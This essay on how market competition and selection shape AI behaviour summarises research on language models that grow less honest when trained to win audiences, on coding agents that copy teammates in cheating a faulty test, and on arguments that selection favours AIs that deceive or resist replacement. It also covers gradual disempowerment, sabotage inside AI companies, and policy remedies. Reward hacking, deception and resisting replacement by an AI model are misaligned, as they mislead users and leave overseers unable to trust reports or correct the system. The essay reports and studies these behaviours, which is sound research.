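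Hendrycks expects companies that let AI make more decisions with less oversight to outcompete more cautious ones. The systems that spread would then be good at winning, and might deceive people or resist replacement if that helped. Kinship, repeated dealings and reputation give people reasons to treat each other well, but he doubts that these would make AIs kind to people, because an AI may have more in common with other AIs and more to gain from them.

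Developers choose their models' traits on purpose, as Muir did when he bred peaceful hens, so the selection of AI models differs from evolution in the wild. Hendrycks himself recommends designing AI motives carefully. But Muir did not have to sell his hens against those of a rival breeder, whereas a developer that loses customers to a more flattering model may have to change its own honest one.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could gradually lose influence even if no AI deceives anyone and every individual decision to replace people looks reasonable. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and voters. If AI takes over most of this work, institutions that neglect people will no longer suffer for it, and those that spend less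 on people may grow faster.

The argument is about long-run incentives, and people could still use their remaining votes and property to protect themselves. They might have to act early, because a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies depends less on its citizens than one that taxes wages.

### Models trained to win audiences

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether competition for an audience makes language models less honest. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, played by another model, commented on both and chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's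 comments. A stronger model checked the resulting texts for false claims and other harmful content.

Training produced modest gains. Trained models' win rates against their untrained versions were 0.1 to 7.5 percentage points above an even split. Harmful content rose in nine of ten comparisons, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The table gives the share of messages that contained false claims.

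| | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

The abstract reports 188.6 per cent more disinformation on social media, where it rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. The figure is correct, but most posts were still accurate, and Llama's posts became more accurate with training. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these results come from different training methods. The method that raised Llama's sales by 6.3 points raised its false claims by only 5.7 per cent.

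The most puzzling result is that training hardly helped Qwen's sales pitches to win, yet their false claims rose by about half. Perhaps any further training of this kind makes a model less honest, whether or not the audience rewards lies. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would help to show whether the rise came from the audience's preferences or from the training itself. El and Zou also checked whether people respond like the simulated audience, and human readers preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons.

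### Cheating that spreads

Bad behavior can also spread among AI systems without any new training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents that wrote computer programs. Each task included a faulty test that a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade cheating by writing a program that merely gave the answer this test expected. An honest agent could fail the test or report it.

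Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams, where agents could read a record of what teammates had submitted, a third cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything. Vaid traced the higher rate to a sentence telling agents in teams that programs which passed the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams who were not given it.

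The next table brings together results from several of the experiments, all with the same OpenAI model.

| What the agents saw | Share who cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted and then reversed after an audit | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

The reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, but its rejections did not undo the effect of showing agents how to cheat. Vaid planted one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Three rounds after agents first saw its work and began to respond, the share who cheated had risen from 11 to 30 per cent, compared with only 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. Warnings were less effective if the system had already accepted a cheat. In that case, 82 per cent of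 agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20 per cent if the cheat had no label.

Cheating spread in these experiments by imitation rather than replacement, since no agent disappeared and no model changed. The habit can also fade. All 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on a second problem, and an agent that took over with only its predecessor's notes cheated little more than usual. But 70 per cent of the agents that stayed in one conversation cheated again on a new problem.

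The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid warns that the ranking may depend on the setting, since another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI one. Buyers who count only passed tests would favour agents that cheat. Suppose an honest agent solves 85 per cent of fair tasks and fails the faulty tests, while a less able agent solves 80 per cent of fair tasks and passes 94 per cent of faulty tests by cheating. If 10 of 100 tasks have faulty tests, the honest agent passes 76.5 on average and the cheating agent 81.4. The cheating agent scores higher whenever more than about 5 per cent of the tests are faulty.

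### When competition helps users

Competition can also protect users from badly aligned AI. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies a person who consults several AI systems, none of which has exactly her preferences. Collina, Goel and colleagues prove that she can do about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned system if her preferences are close to a weighted average of the systems' preferences.

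Suppose she cares only about accurate advice. Two assistants each put a weight of 1 on accuracy. The first also puts a weight of 2 on selling her product A, while the second, which works for a competitor, puts a weight of −1 on selling it. In an average that counts the first assistant for one-third and the second for two-thirds, the commercial motives cancel and only accuracy remains. If both assistants favored product A, with weights of 2 and 1, no average would cancel these motives. A wider variety of systems makes the condition easier to meet. The guarantee also holds approximately when she picks the best single assistant after a trial period.

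In El and Zou's sales experiment, both pitches came from the same model and aimed to sell the same product, so their biases did not cancel. Most companies want users to spend more time with their products, and choosing between them may not remove that bias. Even competition that served every user perfectly could harm other people, for example if an AI system helped a user cheat them.

A careful assistant may need a minimum number of users before it can win more from an assistant that tells people what they want to hear. In a mathematical model of such a market, users learn from hindsight and from each other, and a public record of harm accumulates. Below a critical level of adoption, users drift back to the approval-seeking assistant, and above it the careful one almost certainly takes over. The community must also be small enough, or share information fast enough, for the takeover to happen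 before the community uses up its resources. The outcome can still be bad, because the community may be stuck with the careful assistant even if the assistant's definition of harm differs from the community's or some harm appears only after everyone has switched.

### Changing what buyers and regulators reward

Five tools could change which AI systems succeed. They differ in how early they act and in which harms they cover.

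Release tests act earliest, because a system that fails does not reach the market. Vaid's results suggest that a program should be accepted only after it passes tests its developers did not know in advance. Testers can detect small changes if they check enough messages. They would need roughly 6,700 messages from each model to reliably distinguish a false-claim rate of 0.9 per cent from one of 1.4 per cent, but AI makes that many easy to produce.

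Procurement works like the research funder who paid for care. A government that buys a lot of AI might influence the market without regulating it, but only if it rewards the right behavior. In the example of the two programming agents, a buyer who counted an honest report of a faulty test as a success would score the honest agent 86.5 and the cheat 81.4. Large purchases could also push a careful product past the critical level of adoption.

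Public incident records help customers avoid careless companies. Under California's SB 53, companies report serious incidents to a state office, which publishes only anonymous summaries, so customers can't tell whose model failed. But naming companies may put honest ones at a disadvantage. If one company has 10 incidents and reports them all, while another has 20 and reports 5, the more careful company looks worse. Records therefore need auditors, such as those that Illinois will require, and the penalty for hiding an incident needs to be greater than the harm to a company from reporting it.

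Unlike customers' choices, liability makes a developer pay for harm to people who never chose its product. But a company can lose only what it has. If a company worth $50 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $500 million.

Compulsory insurance can make companies pay for rare harms before they happen. Suppose a careless company has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss, while a careful one avoids the risk by spending $5 million a year. The careless company has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without an accident, and by then it has saved $50 million. Insurance priced at the expected loss would charge it $10 million a year from the start, so it would have higher costs than the careful company even if it never had an accident. This works only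 if insurers can tell the two companies apart, and no insurer could cover a catastrophe that affected everyone.

Release tests are therefore the most important of the five tools for the worst harms, because the others mostly respond to what a system has already done. For ordinary harms, liability with compulsory insurance probably does more, since regulators don't have to foresee each fault. But all five mainly cover products on the market. Anthropic writes in its policy that dangerous sabotage by AI is most likely in the near term inside the AI companies themselves, where systems could influence how developers train their successors. Release tests and the risk of losing customers don't affect a model that is never sold, so only inspection inside the company can reach it.
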